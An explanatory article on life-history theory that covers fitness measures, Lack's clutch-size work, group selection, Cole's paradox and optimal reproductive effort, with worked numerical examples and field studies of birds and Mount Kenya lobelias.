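# Life-history theory and why evolved organisms do not maximize reproductive effort

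## What natural selection maximizes, and how biologists measure it

Life-history theory is the part of evolutionary biology that deals with how long organisms grow before they breed, how often they breed, how many young they raise at a time and how soon they die. It treats these as traits that natural selection acts on, like the length of a beak. Individuals differ in these traits, and some of the differences pass from parent to offspring. An inherited type that leaves more descendants than others becomes more common.

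Almost no organisms turn everything they have into offspring as fast as they can, although that account might lead one to expect it. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, searched the literature for semelparous animals, those that breed once and then die, and estimated that they make up about 5,000 of the million named species, or 0.5%. The count is rough. For example, published work identifies only 30 semelparous species of ray-finned fish, whereas an older estimate that 1% of fish breed this way would imply about 2,700. Even if the error is large, semelparous animals are a small minority, and many of them, including salmon, grow for years before they breed.

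Plant species also use only part of their energy for reproduction, from near zero to 40% over a lifetime, according to Pianka's *Optimal Reproductive Tactics*, and annuals mostly use a larger share than perennials. Wild birds can generally raise extra chicks that researchers add to their nests, as *Experimentally increased brood size accelerates actuarial senescence and increases subsequent reproductive effort* notes, so their natural broods seem smaller than the parents could manage.

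Some economists have recently raised a similar question, arguing that competition among AI-run firms would favour those that reinvest the most. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to leave the descendants of the most patient investors in control of most resources. Patel, a podcast host, has since applied the selection argument to AI-run firms.

### Three ways of counting offspring

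"Leaving the most descendants" is ambiguous. The easiest thing to count is the offspring from a single breeding attempt, such as the eggs in one nest or the seeds from one summer. That count alone is a poor measure of what selection favors, because a parent that ruins its health to raise six young this year may raise none next year.

Expected lifetime offspring, which biologists write as R₀, adds up the offspring from every breeding attempt, weighted by the chance of surviving to that attempt. It does not account for when offspring are born, so two types that average four offspring per lifetime have the same R₀, even if one produces them by age two and the other by age twenty.

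The growth factor, written λ (lambda), is the number that multiplies a type's population in one time step. If the step is a year, a type with λ = 1.1 grows by 10% a year, and one with λ = 1 stays the same size. *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees* (2023) treats λ as the most fundamental measure of fitness for a population whose members pass through different stages of life. This is because λ can be used to predict whether a rare mutant will invade. A mutant with a slightly different schedule of breeding and survival can be expected to spread if its λ is higher than that of the population around it, and to die out if its λ is lower. Fitness in this sense is the long-run rate at which a type's descendants multiply relative to other types.

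### A worked life table

Biologists calculate both R₀ and λ from a life table, which lists the chance of surviving to each age and the average number of offspring at that age. They usually include only females, to avoid counting the same offspring once for each parent. The invented numbers below describe an animal that can breed at ages one, two and three, and dies after that.

| Age (x) | Chance of surviving from birth to that age (lₓ) | Daughters per female alive at that age (mₓ) | Daughters per newborn female (lₓmₓ) | The same, divided by 2ˣ |
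|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | 1.000 |

Lifetime offspring is the total of the fourth column. Of 100 newborn females, 50 reach age one and have 100 daughters between them, 30 reach two and have 150, and 20 reach three and have 100. That makes 350 daughters for 100 females, so R₀ = 3.5.

To find the growth factor, λ, suppose the population doubles every year and there are 800 births this year. Then there were 400 births last year, 200 the year before, and 100 the year before that. Half of last year's 400 are alive, and these 200 one-year-olds have two daughters each, making 400. Of the 200 born two years ago, 60 survive and have five daughters each, making 300. Of the 100 born three years ago, 20 survive and have 100 daughters between them. The total is 800, which matches this year's births,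 so doubling is consistent with the table and λ = 2.

The general form of this bookkeeping is the Euler–Lotka equation, after the mathematicians Leonhard Euler and Alfred Lotka:

Σ λ⁻ˣ lₓ mₓ = 1

In words: take the daughters that a newborn female can expect at each age, divide each number by the growth of the population up to that age, and the results must add up to one. The unknown is λ, and only one positive value fits. For most life tables there is no neat formula, so people find it by trial. Here λ = 1 gives a sum of 3.5, which is too large, λ = 3 gives about 0.54, which is too small, and λ = 2 gives 1. (Setting λ to 1 simply returns R₀. A type therefore has an R₀ of exactly one when its numbers are steady.)

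The last column of the table shows that early offspring count for more in a growing population. A newborn female can expect one daughter at age one and another at age three, but the early daughter contributes 0.5 to the sum and the late one 0.125, a quarter as much. The risk that the mother dies first does not explain this difference, because lₓ already accounts for it. Kokko (2021) explains in *The stagnation paradox* that the population is smaller earlier on, so one offspring added then makes up a larger share of the gene pool. An early daughter can also start having daughters of her own before her younger sister is born.

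A second hypothetical type skips breeding at age one and survives better as a result. Its chances of reaching ages one, two and three are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35, and it has five daughters at two and five at three. It averages 2.25 + 1.75 = 4 daughters over a lifetime, more than the early breeder's 3.5, but its growth factor is lower, at about 1.80. Once both types are growing steadily, the early breeders multiply by 1,024 in ten years and the late breeders by about 350, so the late breeders' share of the population shrinks every year.

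### What happens when the population stops growing

No population doubles for long. Once growth has stopped, lifetime offspring is sometimes the right measure. Kokko credits the theorists Mylius and Diekmann with showing that the choice of measure depends on how crowding limits the population, and the two invented types are enough to show why.

Suppose first that crowding multiplies every newborn's chance of reaching its first birthday by the same factor, whatever its type, and doesn't affect older animals. A population of early breeders stops growing when that factor falls to 1/3.5, since each newborn female then leaves one daughter on average. A late breeder in the same conditions leaves 4/3.5, or about 1.14, so late breeders spread and crowding gets worse. Once the late breeders' numbers level off, an early breeder leaves only 0.875 daughters on average, so the type with the higher R₀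 wins.

Suppose instead that crowding halves the chance of surviving each year for animals of every age. That halves both growth factors. The early breeders go from 2 to 1 and hold steady, while the late breeders go from 1.80 to 0.90 and disappear, because they face the extra risk more times before they have any young. The winner is the type with the higher λ in the uncrowded table, even though the other type has the higher R₀ there.

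A stable population is therefore not enough to justify maximizing lifetime offspring, although researchers often proceed as if it were. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* (2015) criticizes models in anthropology and elsewhere for this. It accepts that the number of lifetime offspring determines how gene frequencies change over a short period in a population of constant size. In the second case above, a late breeder living under the actual crowding would leave about 0.78 daughters, which correctly predicts its decline. The error is to calculate R₀ from one fixed table and look for the strategy that maximizes it, because each successful strategy changes the crowding that the next one faces.

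This also explains how fitness can keep improving while populations do not grow any faster. In the first case, λ was 1 both before the late breeders arrived and after they took over, although they were the fitter type. Kokko calls this the stagnation paradox, and points out that nobody supposes shark or ginkgo populations grew more slowly in the Triassic because the organisms have kept evolving since. Her best evidence comes from a laboratory experiment that has followed the bacterium *Escherichia coli* for more than 70,000 generations. Evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors when the two compete in one flask. When grown alone, however, they yield fewer cells than the ancestor did, partly because their cells are larger. Measuring a type by itself can therefore give the wrong answer about which type selection favours.

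### Effort, allocation and reproductive value

Life-history theory is the study of why organisms have the survival and breeding rates taken as given in the life tables above, and not better ones. Kokko observes that without limits, selection would produce what biologists call a Darwinian demon, a creature that matures at birth, lives forever and breeds at an infinite rate. In 1930 R. A. Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, saw the interesting problem as one of budgeting. In a passage that Pianka quotes, he asked what circumstances would make it profitable to divert "a greater or lesser share of the available resources towards reproduction". He treated this as separate from the question of which bodily mechanism divides the resources.

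The answer starts with the principle of allocation: energy, time or material that an organism uses for one function is not available for another. A plant that puts sugar into seeds cannot put the same sugar into roots. Pianka gives the example of white Leghorn hens, among which the strains that lay the most eggs when young also show the fastest decline in laying with age. But we can't tell from the principle alone whether diverting resources to eggs will take a tenth of the parent's remaining life or nearly all of it.

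Reproductive effort is the share of available resources that an organism spends on producing and raising offspring in a given period. Counting offspring does not measure it. A poppy may set four seeds in poor conditions and a third of a million in rich ones, but those figures alone do not show which plant used the larger share of its resources. Researchers often compare the weight of reproductive tissue with that of the whole body, or record how much weight a parent loses, but Pianka regards the tissue ratio as a crude first approximation. A large first clutch may take less effort from a lizard that comes out of winter fat than the smaller clutches she lays later from depleted reserves. Weighing also misses the danger that a parent runs while breeding, which is part of reproductive effort. Pianka suggests that the best working measure might be the effect of breeding now on breeding success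 later.

That requires a way to weigh future offspring against present ones, which R. A. Fisher supplied in the same book. An individual's reproductive value is its expected contribution to the gene pool of future generations. Biologists calculate it by adding the offspring due now to those expected later, with the later ones weighted by the individual's chance of surviving to have them and discounted for population growth. Residual reproductive value is the part expected from breeding after the current attempt.

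In the early breeder's doubling population, a three-year-old has five daughters and will not breed again, so her reproductive value is 5 and her residual value is zero. A two-year-old has five daughters now and a two-in-three chance of living to have five more next year, when each will count for half as much. That adds about 1.67, for a total of 6.67. A one-year-old has two daughters now and a 60% chance of becoming a two-year-old worth 6.67, again discounted by half. That adds 2, for a total of 4.

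These figures show the value of a parent's survival, measured in offspring. If a one-year-old could raise a larger brood but died from the effort, she would need more than two extra daughters to increase her type's growth factor. With one extra, she would have three daughters at age one and none afterwards. Since half of all newborns live to that age, the growth factor would fall from 2 to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, even though her brood had grown by half. With two extra, it would stay at 2. For a three-year-old, any extra daughter is a net gain. Pianka's general rule is that investment in current reproduction should vary inversely with the expectation of future offspring.

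The number of extra daughters needed to offset a fatal reproductive effort also depends on whether the population is growing. If newborn deaths keep the population of early breeders constant, as in the first case of crowding, later daughters are no longer discounted for population growth. The same one-year-old can then expect three daughters at age two and two at age three, all counted at full value, so her residual reproductive value rises from 2 to 5. Selection would favor a fatal effort at age one only if it produced more than five daughters beyond her usual two.

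## Lack's work on clutch size, 1947 to the 1980s

In 1947 David Lack, an English ornithologist, proposed an explanation for why each species of bird lays a typical number of eggs. He argued that clutch size matches "the average maximum number of young for which the parents can find enough food" (quoted in Ricklefs 2000, *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*). He looked at one nest at a time and did not use Fisher's reproductive value.

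If daughters tend to lay as many eggs as their mothers did, the most common clutch size should be the one from which the most young survive to breed. A pair that lays too few eggs raises fewer young than it could have fed, while one that lays too many spreads the same food over more chicks. Some of those chicks starve and others leave the nest too thin to survive the winter, so fewer reach breeding age than from a smaller clutch.

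Biologists now call this number the Lack clutch. In *Clutch Size*, Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991) set out when selection should favour it. The Lack clutch maximizes lifetime success in an animal that breeds only once or has very few opportunities to breed, but not if raising a large brood reduces the parent's later success.

### Starlings, swifts and the tropics

Lack's most direct evidence came from comparing broods of different sizes. Among starlings that Swiss ornithologists had ringed in the nest, young from the largest broods were less likely to survive their first months, and broods of seven or eight produced no more survivors than broods of five. Lack's student Christopher Perrins later added chicks to the nests of swifts, which usually lay two or three eggs, to make broods of four. These broods fledged fewer young than broods of three.

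Lack also relied on Reginald Moreau's 1944 finding that birds lay more eggs at high latitudes than in the tropics. Tropical species lay roughly half as many eggs as comparable species in the northern temperate zone. Forest nests in Arizona, for example, hold 4.61 eggs on average, compared with 2.58 in subtropical Argentina. Lack attributed the difference to the long summer days at high latitudes, which give parents more hours to collect food.

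Day length can't be the whole explanation. Some small mammals also have larger litters at higher latitudes, and *Evolution of Litter Size* points out that they are nocturnal, so the long summer days leave them less time to forage. The review also notes that food supply doesn't explain why species that share a habitat and a diet lay different numbers of eggs.

Alexander Skutch, who studied tropical birds closely, offered a better explanation in 1949. He argued that hard winters kill many birds at high latitudes and that the survivors form an expanding population in which an unusually large share of the young live to breed, so the largest families contribute most to the next generation. Walter Jetz and two colleagues later compared 5,290 species and found the largest clutches in seasonal environments and among birds that nest in cavities, according to Mongabay's *Why do different species of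 bird lay different numbers of eggs?* (2008). The seasonal pattern fits Skutch's account, and the large clutches of cavity nesters suggest that predators matter as well as food, because cavity nests are safer than open ones.

Skutch had also suggested that small broods are harder for predators to find, since the parents visit the nest less often. Lack accepted the logic and proposed testing the idea by counting losses from broods of different sizes. He saw no conflict with his general theory, in which anything that kills more chicks in larger broods reduces the best clutch size.

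### Restraint for the good of the group

Many biologists in the 1940s disagreed with Lack on a more basic point. They believed that birds lay enough eggs to replace the adults that die, and that this balance benefits the population or the species. Skutch, who held a version of this view, thought that tropical birds need fewer young because they live longer, and he could not believe that nature would waste as many offspring as Lack's theory implied. Lack replied that tropical birds raise all the young they can. He pointed out that grey heron populations recover quickly after a severe winter, which they could not do if the normal clutch only replaced the usual deaths.

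V. C. Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at Aberdeen, developed the opposing view most fully in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that a colony whose members all bred as fast as they could would overexploit its food and die out, and that a colony that restrained its breeding would survive and replace it. He proposed that social behaviour such as communal display let animals regulate their own numbers. When individual advantage conflicted with the safety of the group, he thought group selection was bound to win. In an interview for Web of Stories, the theorist John Maynard Smith recalled that his friends and colleagues accepted the book uncritically, except for the population geneticists and a few people like Lack.

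Selection within a colony works against restraint. If one bird in a hundred is a mutant that does not hold back, and these mutants leave 10% more breeding offspring per generation than their neighbours, they make up more than half of the colony after 50 generations. Overbreeding may eventually ruin the colony, but restraint will already be rare there by then. Restraint can persist only if colonies with few or no overbreeders replace the others faster than overbreeders spread within colonies and move between them.

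Maynard Smith's model showed that selection between groups could work in principle. George C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, argued in 1966 that it was nearly always too weak to matter, because selection among individuals is faster and undermines it. Borrello's *Wynne-Edwards, Vero Copner* reports that Wynne-Edwards accepted the theorists' objection at a conference in 1977. He soon changed his mind again and in 1986 published a second book on group selection, which was mostly ignored.

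This argument did more to settle the matter than field observations did. *A Possible Factor in the Evolution* (1970) reports that Wynne-Edwards collected many cases in which animals have more young when their population is sparse and fewer when it is dense. These cases fit both his theory and Lack's. Each bird in a crowded population has less food, and Godfray and colleagues cite evidence that birds lay fewer eggs when food is scarce and that extra food can lead to larger clutches. Individuals that respond to their own food supply produce the same pattern without any restraint on behalf of the group.

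Lack was right that selection acts mainly on individuals, but this did not prove that individuals should raise as many young per nest as they can feed. Wynne-Edwards had rightly accused him in 1955 of confusing fecundity with fitness. Moreau had made the same point in 1944, without appealing to group benefit. He suggested that raising successive broods of five might shorten the parents' lives so much that smaller broods would give them more offspring in total. Lack set such possibilities aside with the phrase "if other things are equal". Ricklefs thinks that the fight over group selection made Lack dogmatic about this and held back life-history theory until the mid-1960s.

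### An example with numbers

Invented figures can illustrate Moreau's suggestion. If each chick in a brood of n survives to leave the nest with probability 1 − 0.08n, because more chicks means less food for each, the expected number of fledglings is n(1 − 0.08n). Six chicks give 6 × 0.52 = 3.12 fledglings, compared with 3.00 from five and 3.08 from seven, so six is the most productive brood size.

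We now include the parent's survival and assume that each fledgling counts as 0.2 future breeders. This could mean a 40% chance of surviving to breed, halved because each chick has two parents. We also assume that the parent's chance of surviving to the next year starts at 0.55 and falls by 0.03 for each chick in the brood. A parent that survives counts as one breeder.

| Brood size | Fledglings | Future breeders from the brood | Parent's chance of surviving | Total |
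|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.72 | 0.544 | 0.43 | 0.974 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.600 | 0.40 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 3.12 | 0.624 | 0.37 | 0.994 |
| 7 | 3.08 | 0.616 | 0.34 | 0.956 |

If the young breed at one year old, the total is the type's growth factor, λ, which is highest for a brood of five. A sixth chick adds 0.12 fledglings, or 0.024 future breeders, but lowers the parent's chance of survival by 0.03. Five remains the best brood size for any reduction in survival between 0.024 and 0.056 per chick. Below that range six is best, and above it the best brood is four or fewer.

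Birds that raise five chicks have an advantage of only 0.6% a year over birds that raise six. After a century at these rates, the ratio of six-chick to five-chick birds would have fallen to 55% of its starting value. Selection can act for that long, but a field study lasting a few seasons could not detect so small a difference. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, a recent meta-analysis, finds that the real survival cost is small in most birds.

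A shortage of eggs can reduce the best clutch much further, even if the parent runs no extra risk. Many insects leave their eggs on a food source and never feed the young. Suppose a female has six eggs and the survival formula above applies at each place she lays. Laying all six in one place gives 3.12 survivors, but laying one in each of six places gives 6 × 0.92 = 5.52. She should lay the full Lack clutch only if suitable places are rare. Godfray and colleagues report that, in the few experiments available, insects and other invertebrates lay considerably fewer eggs at a time than the Lack clutch.

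They also describe an exception that supports the reasoning. Some parasitic wasps inject a single egg into another insect, and the egg divides into up to several thousand identical larvae. The mother gets a larger brood without using more eggs, and the larvae have no genetic conflict with one another. These wasps have the largest broods of any insects that develop this way inside a host.

### Adding and removing chicks

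Researchers test Lack's hypothesis by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If the hypothesis holds, parents whose brood size is unchanged should raise more surviving young than parents with extra chicks or fewer. Godfray and colleagues reviewed these experiments in 1991 and found that in most of them the natural clutch was equal to the most productive size or a little smaller.

In *Lack's Clutch Size Hypothesis*, Vander Werf (1992) combined 42 studies in which researchers had enlarged broods. Parents with extra chicks fledged significantly more young than parents with normal broods, by an average of 0.55 standard deviations (standard error 0.22). He concluded that the evidence was against Lack, since the birds could raise more young than the number of eggs they laid.

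Parents may raise fewer chicks than they could because doing so protects their own survival. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) gives the example of kestrels, in which larger broods produce more surviving young but reduce the parents' survival enough to lower the number of surviving young they produce over a lifetime. If this were the general explanation, one might expect long-lived species to hold back the most and to show the largest gains from extra chicks, but Vander Werf found that adult survival made no difference to his results.

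The experiments have weaknesses that can bias the results in either direction. Adding a hatched chick spares the mother the effort of producing and incubating another egg, so the method makes large clutches look less demanding than they are. Many of the studies also used nest boxes, where birds breed at unnaturally high densities with fewer predators and parasites. And counting fledglings does not distinguish thin chicks from fat ones, although a thin chick may well die in its first winter.

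### What each pair can raise

The last of these problems mattered for the great tits of Wytham Woods, near Oxford. Researchers there have put up nest boxes and ringed the birds for decades, so they can tell which fledglings come back to breed. In 1988 Richard Pettifor, Christopher Perrins and Robin McCleery used brood manipulations at Wytham to argue for individual optimization, the idea that each female lays the number of eggs that suits her own condition and territory. On this view, a female that lays eight eggs would do worse with ten, even if ten is best for another female.

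Pettifor (2001), in *The individual optimization of fitness*, reports the fullest test of the idea, with ten years of data from 1,392 great tit nests. The researchers had changed the brood size in 575 of them. They compared the number of young in each nest at ringing with the number of eggs the female had laid:

| Young at ringing, compared with eggs laid | Nests | Average number fledged |
|---|---|---|
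| At least two more | 167 | 10.96 |
| Within one | 646 | 8.68 |
| At least two fewer | 579 | 5.68 |

Nests with at least two extra young fledged 26% more chicks than controls, so the birds appear to lay too few eggs if only fledglings are counted. But chicks in enlarged broods were lighter. The researchers also counted recruits, the young that survived to join the breeding population. The fitted curve for recruits peaked at 0.42 chicks above the female's own clutch, which was not significantly different from zero. Enlarged broods did not produce significantly more recruits than controls in any single year. The manipulation did not affect the parents' survival, so the lower parental survival in the worked example above can't be what limits clutches at Wytham. Instead, chicks from enlarged broods survived less well after leaving the nest.

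This weakens Vander Werf's case against Lack, because Vander Werf counted fledglings, while Lack said that the normal clutch should be the one that leaves most young "surviving to become parents". However, a result of "not significantly different from zero" does not rule out a modest gain from an extra chick, particularly since few fledglings survive to breed, which keeps the numbers of recruits small.

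Individual optimization also explains why birds with the largest clutches often fledge the most young, even though other birds would do worse if they laid as many eggs. In a hypothetical example with two pairs, each chick from a clutch of n eggs survives with probability 1 − 0.06n in the better territory and 1 − 0.10n in the worse one. The first pair does best with eight eggs and fledges 4.16 young. The second does best with five and fledges 2.5; with eight, it would fledge only 1.6. Someone who only compared the two nests might wrongly conclude that selection favoured larger clutches, because the average clutch, 6.5, is smaller than the most productive one.

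The Wytham data support this interpretation. When birds with natural clutches of different sizes all reared the same number of chicks, those that had laid more eggs than the number they reared produced the most recruits, and those that had laid fewer produced the fewest. The females that laid large clutches were better parents, or had better territories or mates.

Other researchers disputed the conclusion. Nadav Nur analysed the same great tit data and found no individual optimization, a disagreement that Godfray and colleagues trace to different statistical methods. In the 1990s, *Clutch-Size Manipulations in Yellow-Headed Blackbirds* identified only three studies that had supported the central prediction, one on magpies and two on great tits. Tinbergen and Both, in *Is clutch size individually optimized?*, tested the hypothesis more directly, again with great tits. They equalized the sizes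 of broods that had hatched on the same date from clutches of different sizes, to see whether the birds that had laid more eggs did better. Later researchers list this experiment among those that failed to support the hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore seems to hold at Wytham and in a few other places, but not for birds in general. Variation between good and bad years may also explain small clutches, as Perrins himself had proposed with Mark Boyce.

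### Few large offspring or many small ones

Lack's calculation fixes the food supply and asks how many young should share it. Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell approached the same problem from the other side in 1974, by asking how much a parent should give to each offspring. The parent has a fixed amount of resources, R, and gives each offspring an amount s, so it has R/s offspring. Each one survives with probability w(s), which rises with s but with diminishing returns. The parent's success is the number of offspring multiplied by the survival of each:

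W = (R/s) × w(s)

W is highest where w(s)/s, the survival gained per unit of resources, is highest. At that point w′(s) = w(s)/s, so a small amount of extra resources adds as much survival when divided among existing offspring as when used to produce another one. On a graph of survival against size, a straight line from the origin just touches the curve at this point.

For instance, suppose an offspring of size s survives with probability w(s) = 1 − 1/s, so that one of size one or less always dies, and the parent has R = 12 units to spend. Eight offspring of size 1.5 each survive with probability 1/3, which gives 2.67 survivors. Four of size three survive with probability 2/3, which also gives 2.67. Six of size two survive with probability 1/2, which gives three, the maximum. A parent with 24 units should have twelve offspring, still of size two. R does not affect the best size, so a richer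 parent should have more offspring, not larger ones, as long as the survival curve stays the same.

Godfray and colleagues note that this model and Lack's often give the same answer when the parent is maximizing what it gains from a single clutch. They differ when the young later compete with each other for food, because the resources the parent puts into each egg no longer determine how well the offspring does.

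The two main assumptions have some support. Barry Sinervo and Raymond Huey removed yolk from lizard eggs and got small but healthy hatchlings, which ran more slowly and were probably easier for predators to catch. The trade-off between size and number is harder to see across species, because larger animals have more resources to put into offspring. Lack found that species of waterfowl with larger clutches lay smaller eggs. A later analysis that tried to correct for body size found that clutch size explained only 13% of the variation in egg weight, and a reanalysis with better corrections raised this to at least 29%. *The offspring-size/clutch-size trade-off in mammals* (2006) reports that offspring size and number are inversely proportional, as Smith and Fretwell assumed, after accounting for the different resources available to species of different sizes.

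## Cole's paradox and the theory of optimal effort, 1954 to 1974

In 1954 LaMont Cole, an ecologist at Cornell University, published a calculation suggesting that survival after breeding had almost no value. He compared an annual species, whose members breed at age one and die, with a perennial species whose members breed every year and never die. Gleeson (1987), in *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*, quotes his conclusion that an annual's gain in growth rate from becoming perennial would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size".

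To see why, suppose that each female has ten daughters a year, all of which survive. After a year, an annual has left ten descendants, so her type's growth factor, λ, is 10. A perennial has left ten and is still alive, so λ is 11. An annual with eleven daughters would do just as well. Many plants set thousands of seeds, and one more would presumably take very little effort, whereas staying alive for centuries takes wood, bark and deep roots. Cole's paradox is that oak trees exist even though, on these figures, they should not.

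Cole reached the result through a version of the Euler–Lotka equation:

1 = λ⁻¹ + bλ⁻ᵃ − bλ⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ⁿ⁾

In Cole's model, an animal first breeds at age a, has b daughters a year and breeds for n years. If a and n are both one, the population's yearly growth factor, λ, is b. If a stays at one and n grows without limit, λ is b + 1. The model omits the risk of dying young. Blomquist (2007), in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*, explains that Cole assumed every individual lives to its maximum age to simplify the mathematics.

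The gain of exactly one offspring also depends on breeding at age one. A population of immortal animals that first breed at four and have eight daughters every year from then on doubles annually. An animal that breeds only once, at four, needs sixteen daughters to match that growth, whereas nine would be enough if both kinds matured at one. Cole knew this, and his own summary was that the value of extra litters depends on how fast the animal matures.

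Blomquist, drawing on Cole's other writings and his training, argues that Cole did not regard the growth rate as a measure of fitness. Cole had studied at Chicago under zoologists who, like Wynne-Edwards, explained many traits by their benefit to the group, and he thought that a species that spent energy on unnecessary offspring would lose out to other species. This account is more convincing than the one in textbooks, which tend to present Cole as puzzled by the existence of perennials. *Life history strategies*, an online ecology text, says he argued that the perennial strategy should not exist. The paradox became famous only in the early 1970s, when a younger generation that did regard the growth rate as a measure of fitness set out to solve it.

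### What a surviving parent is worth

Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by putting the missing deaths back. Let C be the chance that a newborn survives its first year, and P the chance that an adult survives from one year to the next. If an annual has Bₐ offspring and a perennial has Bₚ offspring each year, then:

- annual: λ = C × Bₐ
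- perennial: λ = C × Bₚ + P

The annual grows faster when C × Bₐ is greater than C × Bₚ + P, which rearranges to

Bₐ − Bₚ > P/C

The ratio P/C is the number of newborns that leave as many survivors, on average, as one adult. If 10% of newborns and 80% of adults survive the year, the ratio is eight, so an annual must produce more than eight extra offspring for its population to grow faster than a perennial's. If only one newborn in a thousand survives and adult survival stays the same, the annual must produce more than 800 extra offspring.

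Cole's single extra offspring is the special case in which P equals C. Nobody has to be immortal for that. If half of the newborns and half of the adults die each year, one extra offspring still makes up for the loss of the parent. Cole's mistake was to treat a seedling as no more likely to die than an established tree. (It is easy to read the condition backwards, and *Life history strategies* does so in one sentence, which has a high ratio of adult to newborn survival favouring annuals. A high ratio favours perennials.)

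Eight extra offspring are a smaller proportional increase when the population is growing fast. With the same survival rates, a perennial that has two offspring a year holds its numbers steady, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. An annual needs more than ten to outgrow it, or five times as many. If conditions improve so that the perennial has twelve offspring a year, its numbers double annually. The annual then needs more than twenty, or 1.67 times as many. Selection therefore favors breeding once more readily in a fast-growing population, for the same reason that early daughters counted for more in the life table.

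Young (1990), in *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias*, collected comparisons between short-lived plants that breed once and close relatives that breed repeatedly. The plants that breed once mostly put between 1.5 and 5 times as much into a bout of reproduction as their relatives. In a steady population, a 1.5-fold advantage favours breeding once only if fewer than a third of the repeat-breeder's adults survive the year, while a fivefold advantage favours it if fewer than 80% survive.

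Annuals seem to be common where adults have poor prospects. Course notes from Brown University contrast deserts, where many plants are annuals, with the tropics, where perennials are common. In *Perennation and the Persistence of Annual Life Histories*, Fox modelled a mostly annual population in which a few plants live longer. He found that when adult survival is very low, selection generally increases fecundity and the proportion of plants that reach maturity, and the long-lived plants become rarer.

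### Two lobelias on Mount Kenya

Young tested the idea with field data on two species of giant lobelia that grow above the treeline on Mount Kenya. Both take an estimated 40 to 60 years to reach flowering size. *Lobelia telekii*, which grows on dry slopes, turns its whole stem and root system into a flower spike that can be over three metres long, and then dies. *Lobelia keniensis* grows in wetter ground and has several rosettes of leaves. Each rosette dies after flowering, but the rest of the plant lives on to flower again.

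Because *L. keniensis* flowers only once every several years, Young used a modified version of the condition. In a population of constant size, selection favors breeding once if doing so multiplies seed production by more than 1/(1 − S), where S is the chance that a repeat-breeder survives from one flowering to the next. If S is 80%, a plant that breeds once must produce more than five times as many seeds.

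He and his colleagues followed marked plants for eight years at a wetter site and a drier one, and for three and a half years at a very dry site beyond the species' usual range.

| Site (*L. keniensis*) | Adults surviving each year | Increase in output needed for breeding once to win |
|---|---|---|
| Wetter | 98.8% | about 13 times |
| Drier | 98.4% | about 5 times |
| Very dry | 97.2% | less than 3 times |

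Annual death rates are low at all the sites, but plants at the drier site waited about 14 years between flowerings and those at the very dry site about 16, so the risk of dying before the next flowering adds up. Where the two species meet, *L. telekii* produces an estimated three to four times as many seeds as *L. keniensis*, on a spike four to five times as heavy. A gain of three to five times is far too small to favour breeding once at the wetter site, about enough at the drier one and more than enough at the very dry one, which matches where the two species live.

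The agreement is good, but the very dry site had only 30 adults, of which three died, too few for Young to calculate a margin of error. He also had to use the output of a different species to estimate what *L. keniensis* would gain by breeding once, and the two species have had a long time to diverge in other ways.

### Williams and the cost of reproduction

Charnov and Schaffer's condition takes survival rates as given, but how hard an organism breeds partly determines its survival. George C. Williams had built a theory on this in a 1966 paper, in which he sought to refine Lack's principle. He argued that extra effort now reduces a parent's residual reproductive value by leaving it weaker, smaller or more likely to die. Selection favours the extra effort as long as the gain in current offspring exceeds the loss of future ones.

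Williams expressed this as the largest proportional loss that a given gain could justify. The one-year-old in the first section's doubling population had a residual value of two daughters, so an extra half a daughter from this year's breeding would justify losing up to 25% of that value. In the steady population her residual value was five, so the same gain would justify losing only up to 10%.

Biologists call this loss the cost of reproduction, which Edward and Chapman (2011) define as a negative relationship between reproductive activity and later reproduction or lifespan. Moreau had suggested such a cost for tropical birds in 1944, but Williams made it central to the theory. Lack thought that a bird that raised five chicks when it could have raised six needed a special explanation, whereas Williams expected such restraint from any parent with future reproduction worth protecting. However,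 researchers have often had difficulty detecting a survival cost in field experiments.

He also predicted that species with long adult lives would put less effort into each breeding attempt. Island birds may be an example, since they tend to lay fewer eggs than mainland birds. Islands have fewer predators, which on Lack's reasoning should allow larger broods. *Life history strategies* attributes the smaller clutches to better adult survival, which gives parents more future breeding to lose. Charnov (2005) later sharpened the prediction in *Reproductive effort is inversely proportional to average adult life span*, using a theory of how life histories scale with body size. If adults of one species live twice as long as those of another, they should make half the reproductive effort.

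### The best level of effort

Williams's argument gives the direction of the trade-off but not how far an organism should go. Madhav Gadgil and William Bossert in 1970, and William Schaffer in 1974, treated this as an optimization problem. Let E be reproductive effort, from zero (nothing spent on breeding) to one (everything). Let B(E) be the number of offspring that survive to the next year and P(E) the parent's chance of surviving to the next year. If the young breed at age one and then do as well as their parents, the growth factor is

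λ(E) = B(E) + P(E)

As reproductive effort, E, increases, the number of surviving offspring, B, rises and parental survival, P, falls. At an intermediate optimum, the gain in B from a little more effort equals the loss in P, or B′(E) = −P′(E).

Suppose that B = 2√E and P = 0.9(1 − E²). The square root means that extra effort brings diminishing returns. The first quarter of the parent's resources produces one surviving offspring, and the other three quarters together produce only one more. The E² means that the harm from breeding grows faster as effort increases. The condition for the optimum becomes 1/√E = 1.8E, which gives E ≈ 0.68.

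Suppose instead that B = 2E² and P = 0.9(1 − E). Returns accelerate, since the first half of the parent's resources produces half an offspring and the second half produces one and a half. Each unit of effort still lowers survival by the same amount.

| Effort (E) | Surviving offspring, B = 2√E | Parent's survival, P = 0.9(1 − E²) | λ with diminishing returns | λ with accelerating returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
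| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.68 | 2.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.68 | 1.65 | 0.48 | 2.13 | 1.21 |
| 0.85 | 1.84 | 0.25 | 2.09 | 1.58 |
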